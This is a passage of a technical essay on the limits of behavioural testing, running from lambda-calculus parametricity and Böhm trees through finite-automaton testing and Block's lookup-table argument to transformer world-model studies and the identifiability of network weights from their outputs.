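A function of type α→α→α takes two inputs of type α, one after the other, and returns a result of type α. A function of type ∀α.α→α→α does this for every type α, including numbers, words and other functions. Church's true and false both have this type in System F, a typed lambda calculus due to Jean-Yves Girard and John Reynolds. Selinger proves that they are the only terms that do, up to substitution and η-steps. In the untyped calculus, he writes, the booleans are "just two terms among many".

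He proves this from the shape of the term. A closed term of this type, written out in full, must start with λx.λy. Next comes a variable, which must be x or y. Neither can take an input, because a value of an unknown type α might not be a function. So the term is λx.λy.x or λx.λy.y.

The type ∀α.(α→α)→α→α contains exactly the Church numerals, for a similar reason. The term starts with λf.λx. Its body is either x, which ends the term, or f applied to an input of type α. That input is again either x or f applied to another input, and so on. Every term of System F has a normal form, so the chain stops, and the result is f applied some number of times to x.

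Reynolds's "abstraction theorem" of 1983 gives such results more generally. Wadler (1989), in *Theorems for free!*, calls it parametricity and uses it to derive facts about a function from its type alone. One of his examples is a function that takes a list of values of any type X and returns another such list. The function has no operations that work on values of type X, so it can only reorder, drop or repeat items. Replacing each letter in a list with its character code and then applying the function therefore gives the same result as applying the function first and replacing the letters afterwards. This holds for every function of that type, including those that reverse a list or remove its first item.

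In his derivations, Wadler reads a type as a relation. Parametricity means that, for any relation between the members of two types, a function of type ∀α.α→α→α returns related results when given related inputs at those types.

Let b be a boolean, let Left and Right be the only two members of one type, and let p and q be any two members of another. If a relation pairs Left with p, Right with q, and nothing else, then b Left Right must be related to b p q. So if b Left Right is Left, b p q must be p. Testing b once, on Left and Right, therefore determines what it returns for every pair of inputs of every type.

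The same reasoning applies to numerals. We can relate each number k to the result of applying f to x k times. Zero is then related to x, and adding 1 to the number corresponds to applying f once more. If a term n of the numeral type returns 4 when given the successor operation and 0, then n f x must be f (f (f (f x))), whatever f and x are. *Parametricity in an Impredicative Sort* (2012) uses the abstraction theorem to prove that every closed term of the numeral type behaves as k-fold repetition for some number k.

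Pierce checked 2 × 2 using only one operation and one starting point. For a term with the right type, that test is complete, because no term of that type can pass it and fail a test with a different operation or starting point.

### A selector that inspects its input

Without the type, one trial proves very little. The following function returns its first input unless that input is 7, in which case it returns its second:

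```
isZero  = λn. n (λw.false) true
isSeven = λn. and (isZero (7 pred n)) (not (isZero (6 pred n)))
sel     = λx.λy. isSeven x y x
```

The test for 7 checks that subtracting 7 from a number leaves nothing and that subtracting 6 from it leaves something. Of the 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100, "sel" differs from Church's true on only 99, those in which the first number is 7 and the second is not. But Church's true must always return its first input, so "sel" is not Church's true.

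Böhm's theorem applies here because "sel" has a normal form that differs from λx.λy.x, so a separating context must exist. One is ⟨·⟩ 7 0, which gives 7 for true and 0 for "sel". But a tester can no longer assume that the trials already run are enough, because someone who has not read the definition has no more reason to try 7 than 58.

System F allows the selector but gives it a different type, nat→nat→nat, where nat is the type of numerals, because "isSeven" has to use the first input as a number. A function of type ∀α.α→α→α cannot do that, since its input might be a word or a function. It also cannot compare its input with anything. Wadler uses parametricity to show that nobody can define an equality test that works at every type in this calculus. A language designer can add such a test, but parametricity then fails for terms that contain it. The programming languages Standard ML and Haskell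 therefore mark in a function's type that the function uses equality. The marked type supports a weaker theorem, restricted to relations that match equal things with equal things.

Other additions to the language also let in impostors. Wadler discusses unrestricted recursion, which allows programs that never finish. The boolean type then gains a member that takes two inputs and never returns either, and the numeral type gains one that applies f without end.

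*Relational Parametricity and Control* considers commands that let a program abandon a calculation and return a result immediately. With these commands, the numeral type has closed members that equal no Church numeral. The paper's example, which goes back to Michel Parigot, applies f to an expression that, if evaluated, ends the calculation and returns x as the overall answer. If f uses its input, the result is x, as it would be for the numeral 0. If f ignores its input, the expression is never evaluated and f is applied once, as it would be for the numeral 1. A tester who tried only operations that use their input would mistake this member for 0.

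### Terms without a normal form

Böhm's theorem stops at terms that have normal forms, and this leaves out an important group. A fixed-point combinator is a term Y such that Y f equals f (Y f) for every f. Programmers use such terms for recursion, because f receives as its input the very thing that it is defining. Two of the best known are due to Haskell Curry and Alan Turing:

```
Curry:   Y = λf. (λx. f (x x)) (λx. f (x x))
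Turing:  Θ = (λa.λb. b (a a b)) (λa.λb. b (a a b))
```

Applied to f, Curry's and Turing's fixed-point combinators both unfold into f (f (f (…))) without end. The trees from the proof of Böhm's theorem extend to such terms, and the resulting trees, which may be infinite, are called Böhm trees. Martin Hyland and Christopher Wadsworth proved in 1976 that two terms are contextually equivalent exactly when their Böhm trees are the same up to possibly infinitely many η-steps. For this result, a program counts as finished once the variable at the top of its tree is settled, even if the branches below keep growing. Curry's and Turing's combinators have the same Böhm tree, so no context separates them. Lynn mentions a term, found by Adrian Ducourtial, that returns true when applied to itself and false when applied to any fixed-point combinator.

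Yet no sequence of substitution steps, forwards or backwards, leads from one combinator to the other. Endrullis, Hendriks and colleagues (2014), in *An Introduction to the Clocked Lambda Calculus*, prove this by timing them. They add a mark to the tree for every step that goes into producing it. After a first step to get going, Curry's term takes one step to produce each f:

```
(λx. f (x x)) (λx. f (x x)) → f ((λx. f (x x)) (λx. f (x x)))
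```

Turing's takes two steps for each f:

```
Θ f → (λb. b (Θ b)) f → f (Θ f)
```

For terms like these, which never copy unfinished work, rewriting one into another can change the number of marks in only finitely many places, but the two combinators have different numbers of marks in infinitely many places.

The same method produces infinitely many examples. Applying Turing's combinator to λa.λb. b (a b) gives another fixed-point combinator, which takes four steps for each f. Applying this new combinator to the same term gives one that takes six steps, and so on. None of these combinators can be converted into any of the others, and no context distinguishes any two of them.

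### The same value by different steps

Even among terms with normal forms, a term's behaviour in every context does not determine how it computes its result. The expression "add 2 3" reduces to the numeral 5 after six substitutions, while "5" is already that numeral. The two terms have the same normal form, so they behave the same way in every context, even though only the first performs an addition.

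One could tell them apart by timing them, as Lynn concedes for a simpler pair, (λx.x)(λx.x) and λx.x, where the first may take more time or memory. But one can't measure time or memory within the calculus, where one can only apply terms to each other.

A definition of equivalence can account for running time by requiring equivalent terms to finish in the same number of steps in every context. David Sands defined such an equivalence in the 1990s. It separates "add 2 3" from "5", but it also separates "add 2 3" from the stage its own calculation reaches one step later. Because it no longer groups the stages of one calculation together, it cannot identify the value they share. Accattoli and colleagues regard this as a deep tension rather than a technical fault, because the step count changes as a program runs, while the meaning is supposed to stay the same.

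In their own proposal, they colour the term black and the context white, and count a step only when a function of one colour takes an input from the other.

This count separates λf.f from the numeral 1, which ordinary contexts cannot do. The numeral 1 is λf.λx. f x, and an η-step shortens it to λf.f. Given an operation and a starting point, both return the operation applied once, so λf.f passes every test for the numeral 1. Barendregt shows that no context F can return true for one and false for the other. If it did, allowing η-steps would make true equal false, and the calculus with η-steps is known not to equate them. The number of exchanges differs because λf.f takes one input from the context and hands it back, while λf.λx. f x takes two.

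"Add 2 3" and "5" remain equivalent under the new count, since all six steps of the addition happen within the term. Curry's and Turing's combinators also remain equivalent. Accattoli and colleagues prove that two terms are equivalent in this sense exactly when they have the same Böhm tree, with no allowance for η. Counting exchanges therefore shows how a term interacts with its context, but not the steps it takes between exchanges. Those steps are probably what matters most when testing whether something follows a particular procedure.

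### No general method

A tester cannot replace trials with an algorithm that reads any two programs and reports whether they are equivalent, because no such algorithm exists. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For any program R, consider a function of two inputs that runs R to the end, discards the result, and returns the first input. This function behaves as true if R stops, and otherwise never returns anything. An algorithm that could tell whether any function is equivalent to true would therefore also decide whether R stops.

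Henry Gordon Rice generalised the argument in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on what a program returns, not on how it is written. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property. "Behaves as true" and "behaves as the numeral 2" are both properties of this kind.

The theorem still allows success in many particular cases. If two terms are known to have normal forms, we can reduce both fully and compare the results. Every term in System F has a normal form, so this always works there for equality up to substitution and η-steps. The difficulty is that some programs never stop, and we cannot always tell which ones.

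Rice's theorem applies only to idealised neural networks that can run for an unlimited time with unlimited memory. A network that makes a single pass over an input of fixed size, with numbers stored to a fixed number of digits, always stops and has only finitely many possible inputs. One could therefore decide whether two such networks are equivalent by trying every input, but there are usually far too many to try.

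### What a trained network lacks

A trained network has no types in the sense that parametricity needs. Its parts all receive numbers, and every part can do arithmetic on them. The selector that looks for 7 is easy to build this way. Many networks use a unit that returns its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Writing r for this operation, the sum

```
r(x − 6) − 2·r(x − 7) + r(x − 8)
```

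is 1 when x is 7 and 0 when x is any other whole number. So three units are enough to recognise the exception, and a few more can switch the output over to the second input. Nothing in the design of an ordinary network prevents training from producing such a part.

Calling part of a network a "selector" does not supply the missing type. Wadler notes that parametricity covers functions that can be written as terms of the typed calculus, and that many mathematical models of the calculus also contain functions that are not parametric. A non-parametric function might select its first input when the inputs are numbers and its second when they are words, so a trial with numbers would not show what it does with words. The rules for building terms guarantee parametricity, but training a network doesn't follow those rules.

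A part of a network may also never be placed in every context. In Böhm's theorem, a context can supply a term with any input, including one designed with full knowledge of the term. A part of a network normally receives only the activations that the rest of the network produces, and training adjusts it only for those that came up on the training data. The two terms for addition agree on all numbers, so only an input that is not a number can separate them. For a part of a network, such an input would be a pattern of activations that the earlier layers never produce. Two parts could respond to that pattern in completely different ways, and the network would still give the same answer to every question whichever one it contained.

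## What a finite number of tests can establish

The selector that makes an exception for 7 has a famous counterpart in philosophy. In his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke defines a function called "quus":

```
x quus y = x + y   if x and y are both below 57
x quus y = 5       otherwise
```

Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. When this person gives 125 as the sum of 68 and 57, a sceptic objects that by "plus" they always meant quus, a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All their past sums fit quus as well as they fit addition. Kripke's subject is meaning, and his sceptic goes on to reject other evidence, including how the person is disposed to answer, but the point about past sums is enough to show a limit of testing. There are 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers below 57, and a system that adds every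 one of them correctly may still compute quus. Tests with larger numbers could rule out quus, but not a similar function with a higher threshold.

Without further assumptions, a finite number of trials cannot determine a function that has infinitely many inputs. For finite automata, we can say exactly how much certain assumptions help.

### Histories that a system must keep apart

A deterministic finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states. It always starts in the same state and reads a string one symbol at a time. The current state and the symbol being read determine the next state. Each state is labelled yes or no, and the machine outputs the label of the state it is in when the string ends.

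In the late 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode found a way to use a machine's outputs to work out how many states it needs. They treated two beginnings of a string, x and y, as equivalent if the machine gives the same output for xw and yw, for every continuation w. For parity, this means that for every w, xw is odd exactly when yw is odd.

The beginnings 0000 and 1100 are equivalent, because whatever follows them, the two complete strings have the same parity. The beginnings 0000 and 1000 are not equivalent, because even with nothing added, the first has even parity and the second has odd. Every beginning is equivalent to one of these two, so there are two classes. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can decide a concept exactly when the number of classes is finite. The smallest such automaton has one state for each class and is unique except for the names of its states. For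 parity, this automaton follows the bit-flipping procedure. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it as an example, and adds that a language model may spread the corresponding states over many activations.

The theorem also implies that any deterministic system that gives the right answer for every string, not just the smallest, must be in different states after any two histories that put the smallest machine in different states. This holds whatever the system's procedure and whatever it is made of. Suppose w separates x from y, but the system is in the same state after x as after y. It must then also be in the same state after xw as after yw, so it gives both strings the same answer, and one of those answers is wrong.

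Behavioural tests alone can show that a network's internal states differ. For the 30 parity networks of He and colleagues, 64 tests are enough, because those networks had to handle only six-bit strings. A network cannot be in the same state after reading 100 as after reading 110. If it were, it would give the same answer to 100000 and 110000, but the correct answers differ, and all 30 networks answer both correctly. The six numbers of the running state must therefore differ between a beginning with an odd number of 1s and one of the same length with an even number.

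The theorem requires different states for inputs of different parity, but it doesn't require the same state for inputs of the same parity. A system that stores its whole input and works out the parity at the end is in a different state after every input, so it distinguishes odd from even only because it distinguishes all inputs. Its state determines the parity of the string, but also whether the string is a palindrome. Transformers may be close to this case, since they keep activations for every earlier token.

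### Why complete testing needs a bound

The argument so far assumed that the system answers every string correctly. If strings can be any length, nobody can check this by trying them all. Edward Moore proved in 1956 that for any finite experiment on a machine whose output depends only on its state, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently on other inputs.

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a box with two buttons and a light. For an hour, button 1 turns the light on and button 0 turns it off. A two-state machine would do this, but so would a larger machine that does something else when someone presses button 1 four times in a row.

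A bound on the number of states changes the situation. The lecture recommends trying every sequence of K inputs on a machine with at most K states, which is certain to visit every state. That is not quite enough to determine what the machine does, though. Take a box with one button and three states, whose light is off in the first state, off in the second and on in the third. From the third state, the next press might lead back to the first or to the second:

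```
back to the first:   off, off, on, off, off, on, ...
back to the second:  off, off, on, off, on, off, ...
```

The two machines agree for three presses and differ at the fourth. In general, 2K − 2 inputs are enough to separate any two different machines with at most K states each. We can prove this by grouping the states of both machines by output, which gives at least two groups. We then split the groups by how their states respond to sequences of one input, then two, and so on. Once an increase in length splits no group, longer sequences won't split any either. There are at most 2K states and they start in at least two groups, so at most 2K − 2 increases can split a group.

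*Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) turned this reasoning into a method for checking software. The tester has a known machine and wants to know whether an unknown machine is equivalent to it. The tester uses input sequences that together cover every transition of the known machine. After each transition, the tester applies further inputs whose outputs reveal which state the machine has reached. Without these further inputs, a test can miss a transition that gives the right output but leads to the wrong state.

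Parity needs very few tests under this method. Suppose a machine displays the parity so far after every bit. Entering a 0 then reveals its state, because a 0 leaves the parity as it was. If the machine has at most two states, three strings are enough:

```
00   →  even, even
100  →  odd, odd, odd
110  →  odd, even, even
```

A 0 at the start gives "even" and a 0 after a 1 gives "odd", so the machine must use both of its states. The remaining answers show where each transition leads. A two-state machine that passes these three tests computes the parity of a string of any length.

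So three trials can establish a claim about infinitely many inputs, but only if the machine has at most two states. If it may have up to m states, Chow's method inserts every possible run of m − 2 bits before the final check, which requires 3 × 2^(m − 2) strings. That is 6 strings for three states, 768 for ten, and about 3.2 billion for 32.

The tests cannot establish the bound on the number of states. Chow says that people have to estimate it using their judgement, usually from the design. In his own trials he assumed that there were no extra states. On a five-state part of a process-control system, 48 sequences were enough to reveal a subtle error that simpler methods could have missed. Assuming no extra states is reasonable for a small module that an engineer designed on paper, but a trained network has no such design from which to estimate the bound.

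### The combination lock

A machine with 32 states can have a fault that almost any practical test would miss. Suppose the machine displays the correct parity after every bit, except that it gives the wrong answer for one particular 30-bit string. There are 2^30 = 1,073,741,824 strings of that length and, as with a combination lock, a near miss doesn't help the tester, because a string that matches 29 of the 30 bits still gets a correct answer.

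The machine needs 30 states to record how much of the code it has matched and two more to record the parity of strings that have already failed to match it. These 32 states fit in five bits. Six on/off units can represent twice as many, so even a network as small as those of He and colleagues could in principle contain such an exception. The chance that a million random 30-bit strings include the code is less than one in a thousand.

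Random tests can still put a bound on a system's error rate. If a system answers 1,000 randomly chosen inputs correctly, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 0.3 per cent on inputs chosen in the same way. That is enough for many purposes. But the lock easily meets this standard, since its error rate on 30-bit strings is about one in a billion. The bound also no longer applies when inputs are chosen differently, for instance by a person who knows the code.

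### Block's lookup table

Even a test of every possible input leaves the procedure open. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, used an enormous table to argue this about intelligence. His target is the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. The argument goes as follows:

1. On that view, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to every possible series of remarks is intelligent.
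2. Only finitely many conversations are short enough to type in an hour, so a team of programmers could in principle write out all the sensible ones in advance.
3. A machine that stores these conversations, and finds each reply by looking for one that begins like the present conversation, has the capacity to reply sensibly for an hour.
4. That machine is not intelligent.
5. Therefore the view is false, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

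The argument depends most on its fourth premise. Block supports this premise with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. Jones's excellent moves are no evidence that he is good at chess, and the wit in the machine's replies is likewise the programmers'. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, disputes the step from the premise to the conclusion. It argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its inner processes, is what counts in judging that it lacks intelligence.

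Block claims only that at least one way of producing the right answers doesn't count as intelligence. He allows that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from human minds.

The same construction works for addition. A table of the sums of every pair of 8-bit numbers has 256 × 256 = 65,536 entries and takes up about 74 kilobytes. For every pair, it gives the same answer as a circuit that adds digit by digit and carries, so no test of their answers can tell the two apart.

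The obvious objection is that such a table would be too large. A table for two 32-bit numbers would have 2^64 entries, or about 1.8 × 10^19, and would fill some 76 million terabytes. A table for conversation would be far larger. Block considers an estimate that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour of conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10^1500 possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

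Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because his opponents are offering an account of what intelligence is. Daniel Dennett suggested to him that this account could be amended to exclude any system whose search grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. But this would concede Block's point by putting a condition on the internal processing. Block adds that a machine could also mimic a person without such a table, by calculating the movements of all the particles in that person's body.

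These replies succeed against a definition of intelligence, but not against a claim about a particular trained network. That network has a known size, so the logical possibility of a larger machine is irrelevant. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights occupies two terabytes, so it cannot contain the full table for 32-bit addition. If it correctly adds every pair of 32-bit numbers, it must be using some regularity in the sums.

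A network that correctly adds a hundred randomly chosen pairs of 32-bit numbers that were not in its training data is almost certainly not just looking up the sums. Even a table of a trillion sums would cover only about one in 18 million of the possible pairs. The pairs have to be new because a table of the sums from training might easily fit in the network.

The argument from size doesn't show which regularity the network exploits. The network might carry from right to left, or it might divide the numbers into blocks, look up the sum of each pair of blocks in a small table and then combine the results. The argument doesn't apply to 8-bit numbers, because the full table of sums takes only 74 kilobytes and fits in a small network. It also can't rule out quus or the combination lock, because a system that already adds needs only a little more machinery to make an exception.

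### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the Myhill–Nerode theorem to trained transformers. They represented each taxi journey in Manhattan as a string containing an origin, a destination and then turns such as "N" or "SW". They trained a transformer on these strings to predict the next turn, without giving it the street map. The map had 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links.

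An automaton whose state is the current intersection and the destination can generate exactly the legal routes. To test whether a transformer matched this automaton, earlier researchers had mostly checked whether its preferred next move was legal. Vafa and colleagues show that a model can pass this check almost every time while ignoring the state of the game. Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Two different boards may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before a move is legal on one but not the other.

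They therefore tested longer continuations in two ways. To test compression, they took two routes that led to the same intersection with the same destination, and checked whether the model accepted the same continuations after both. They counted a continuation as accepted if the model gave each of its turns a probability above 1 per cent. To test distinction, they took routes to different states and compared the continuations that separated them on the real map with those that separated them for the model. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct ones that the model finds.

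They trained models on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. The last two columns of the table give the share of routes that remained valid when they replaced 10 or 75 per cent of turns.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | 10% detours | 75% detours |
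|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

Without detours, the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new pairs of origin and destination. Detours at 1 per cent of turns reduced its share of valid routes from 99 to 69 per cent. The model trained on random walks was much more robust to detours, but only 51 per cent of its routes were valid when the researchers forced it to take the legal turn it ranked lowest 75 per cent of the time.

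Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's routes, and it contained impossible streets that crossed above others. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the transformers were very far from recovering the street map.

This conclusion is sound as a claim about behaviour. The models did not have the automaton's extension, and the difference did not show in their near-perfect scores on single turns. Later evidence has weakened the conclusion about what was inside the models. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's activations and found a largely faithful map. At one layer they could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They also inserted the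 activation pattern for one intersection, gave the model a turn, and observed which intersection's pattern grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent.

The model evidently used this information. When Beckmann and colleagues changed the encoded position to an intersection beside the destination, the model could make the turn that would finish the journey from there. They found a separate signal for the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

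The model made errors mainly because it lost track of the current intersection. Its patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, and the signal for the current one weakens at least 60 turns into a journey if the destination is still at least 20 turns away. Another intersection's pattern could then dominate and make an illegal turn likely. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of those in training, but 5.4 per cent of those in the journeys used to reconstruct the map. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference restored much of the model's performance.

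The compression test had a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 failed the test. In every pair, the activations after both routes indicated the correct shared intersection. They then lengthened the continuations by moving the destination further away, without changing the routes. The compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, even though the activations still indicated where both routes had ended in 99.8 per cent of cases.

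So a failed behavioural test can mislead about internal states, just as a passed one can. The new result also warrants some caution. Beckmann and colleagues analysed in detail the model that had done best in 2024, and the street test's first choice was wrong for almost a quarter of streets. A model can have a map and sometimes fail to use it properly, but "faithful" describes this map's intersections better than its streets.

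Changes to training can improve the behaviour too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that the map reconstructed from a model was more consistent when the model also learned to predict its own next internal state. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression when the model learns to predict several turns at once, and that a further addition made the model more robust to detours. Given what Beckmann and colleagues found, these gains may come from better tracking of position as much as from a better map.

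### Planetary orbits

Behavioural tests can establish more if they examine how a system learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave trained models small amounts of data on a new task and studied how the models generalised. If a model organises its inputs by the state of some underlying world, it should tend to treat two inputs alike if they share a state and differently if they don't.

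Their main example was planetary motion. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted the next position almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). When they trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, its predictions were poor. They used a program to search for formulas that fit these predictions. It found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

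This shows that the transformer did not readily extend what it had learned about orbits to forces. It is weaker evidence about what the transformer had needed to learn. Under the Myhill–Nerode argument, a system must distinguish two histories only if their futures differ. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so a light planet and a heavier one can follow practically the same path even though the forces on them differ. Training on positions therefore does little to make a model distinguish them.

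In a related experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained models to output the whole board in the game Othello. The output board was often wrong but had exactly the same legal next moves as the real board. The models seemed to group positions by their legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues later found the same kind of grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar activation patterns.

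Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure on orbits. The 2025 model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with an unrelated code for each bin, so it had to learn which bins were neighbours. It never learned this well, and the best linear fit from its codes to the coordinates had an R² of only about 0.86. Without accurate distances, a model can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

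Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on simpler simulated orbits, using the coordinates themselves, and varied how many past positions each model received. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The researchers call the first model Keplerian, because it seems to fit an ellipse and continue the curve, and the second Newtonian, because it seems to calculate a force and use it to predict the next position. The Keplerian model made more accurate long-range predictions.

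If that description is right, two networks trained on the same task follow different procedures, and the more accurate one is not the one that uses Newton's law. But the probe for force is less decisive than its score suggests. For short time steps, elementary mechanics gives

```
next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position
                + acceleration × (time step)²
```

In these simulations, acceleration is force per unit of mass. A network that is given two positions and accurately predicts the next one has therefore almost calculated the force, whatever procedure it follows, and a linear probe can recover the force just by adding and subtracting.

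## What a network's outputs fix about its insides

Even if someone knows a network's output for every possible input, so that no undiscovered quus-like exception remains, the outputs may not determine the network's weights, and so may not determine the features it computes internally. How much they determine depends on the kind of unit in the network, and a result that holds when two networks' outputs are exactly equal can fail when they are only nearly equal.

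### Symmetries of the weights

Engineers call a unit that applies the operation r, which turns negative numbers into 0, a ReLU (rectified linear unit). Here is a network with one input and two ReLUs in its hidden layer, the layer between input and output:

```
f(x) = 3·r(2x − 1) + 5·r(x + 4)
```

Swapping the two units, along with their weights, gives the same function. Doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weight out of it also leaves the function unchanged, since 3·r(2x − 1) = 1.5·r(4x − 2). Any positive factor works in place of 2.

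Units that apply tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, don't allow rescaling. But because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit leaves the network's outputs unchanged. A layer of six tanh units can be ordered in 720 ways and has 64 combinations of signs, so 46,080 settings of the weights give the same outputs.

Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026) prove in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* that if two settings of a network's weights make the same predictions, any loss that depends only on predictions is equal for both. Which one training reaches must therefore depend on something else, such as the starting weights or a penalty on large weights.

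Reordering or rescaling a network's units makes a concept little harder to find, because the same feature appears in another unit or on another scale. A reversed sign needs more care, because it effectively swaps true and false.

### Tanh networks

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that a network with one hidden layer of tanh units has no other symmetries, provided none of its units is superfluous. A unit is superfluous if its output never varies, if its outgoing weights are zero, or if it duplicates another unit up to sign. When two units are identical, the network's output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights, so it doesn't determine each weight. For example, 3·tanh(z) + 4·tanh(z) equals 5·tanh(z) + 2·tanh(z).

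*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, by Fefferman and Markel, extends the result to any number of layers. Someone who can observe an unknown tanh network's outputs for any inputs has, in principle, enough information to work out the number of layers, the number of units in each, and every weight, up to the order of the units and changes of sign. The theorem assumes that no weight or bias (the constant a unit adds to its weighted sum) is zero, that the biases within a layer differ in absolute value, and that the ratio of two weights leaving the same unit is never a fraction with a small denominator. Weights drawn at random meet these conditions with probability 1.

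The proof extends the network's function to complex numbers, where tanh(z) becomes infinite at πi/2 and at every further step of πi. A hidden unit tanh(wx + b) therefore becomes infinite along a column of evenly spaced points. For tanh(2x + 1), some of them are

```
x = −1/2 + (π/4)i,   −1/2 + (3π/4)i,   −1/2 + (5π/4)i,   ...
```

The points where the output becomes infinite lie in a column, spaced π/2 apart. This spacing gives a weight of 2, and the column's position then gives a bias of 1, both up to a shared sign. The size of the output near these points gives the outgoing weight. In a deeper network, the points where each layer's output becomes infinite cluster around those of the layer before, so the number of levels of clustering gives the number of layers.

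A black-box network can't be queried on complex inputs. Its exact outputs on real inputs determine its outputs on complex inputs, but a tiny error in the measured outputs can make the inferred ones badly wrong.

Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, show how delicate such results are. They point out that networks in practice often have missing connections or zero biases, so they look for a theorem that rules out only duplicate units. No such theorem holds for units that apply "clip", which limits a number to the range from 0 to 1, because

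```
clip(x) − ½·clip(2x) − ½·clip(2x − 1) = 0   for every x
```

The weighted outputs of three different clip units can sum to zero for every input. Vlačić and Bölcskei use this identity to build infinitely many networks, of different depths, that always return zero. They also prove that there are activation functions arbitrarily close to clip for which duplicate units are the only obstacle to identifying a network from its outputs. Whether outputs determine the insides can therefore depend on a difference between activation functions that is too small to measure.

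### ReLU networks

Each ReLU puts a kink in the network's function at the inputs where it switches on. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) lists several algorithms that recover the weights of an unknown ReLU network by querying it and locating these kinks. These algorithms are purely behavioural tests, and they sometimes identify everything inside the network.

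The kink shows where a unit switches, but not on which side it is on. Since r(z) − r(−z) = z, reversing a unit changes the function only by a linear term, and several such terms may cancel. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) gives this pair of networks, which compute the same function:

```
r(x₁ + x₂ − 2)  + r(−x₁ − 1) + r(−x₂ − 1) − 6
r(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + r(x₁ + 1)  + r(x₂ + 1)  − 10
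```

When both inputs are 0, both networks return −6, but all three hidden units are off in the upper network and on in the lower one. Only the lower network has a unit that is active when x₁ is greater than −1.

The pair depends on an exact cancellation that random weights almost never produce. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) says that the symmetries of ReLU networks with one hidden layer are fully understood, and that reordering and rescaling are the only ones outside such special cases. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) mentions only one exception, in which two units switch at exactly the same inputs. The pair above is another exception, since the three units in each network switch along three different lines.

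Some weight settings of deeper ReLU networks provably have no further symmetries. Phuong and Lampert showed this in 2020 for networks whose layers never get wider, although they compared each setting only with other typical ones. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, showed it for networks with no layer narrower than the input. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, showed it for every network with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. The settings they found form an open set, so any sufficiently small change to the weights gives another setting with no further symmetries.

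The word "most" in that title applies to architectures, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a given trained network is identifiable. Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open set of weights that can't be determined from the network's function, even though no smaller version of the network computes the same function. In experiments on networks with random starting weights, Grigsby and colleagues found that the probability of having no hidden symmetries falls towards 0 as networks get deeper and rises towards 1 as they get wider. Large modern networks are both deep and wide, so this finding doesn't clearly indicate whether they have hidden symmetries.

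A network with one unit in each of two hidden layers is too narrow for these theorems, but it shows how a symmetry can hide:

```
r(r(x) − 5)     = r(x − 5)
r(r(x − 1) − 4) = r(x − 5)
```

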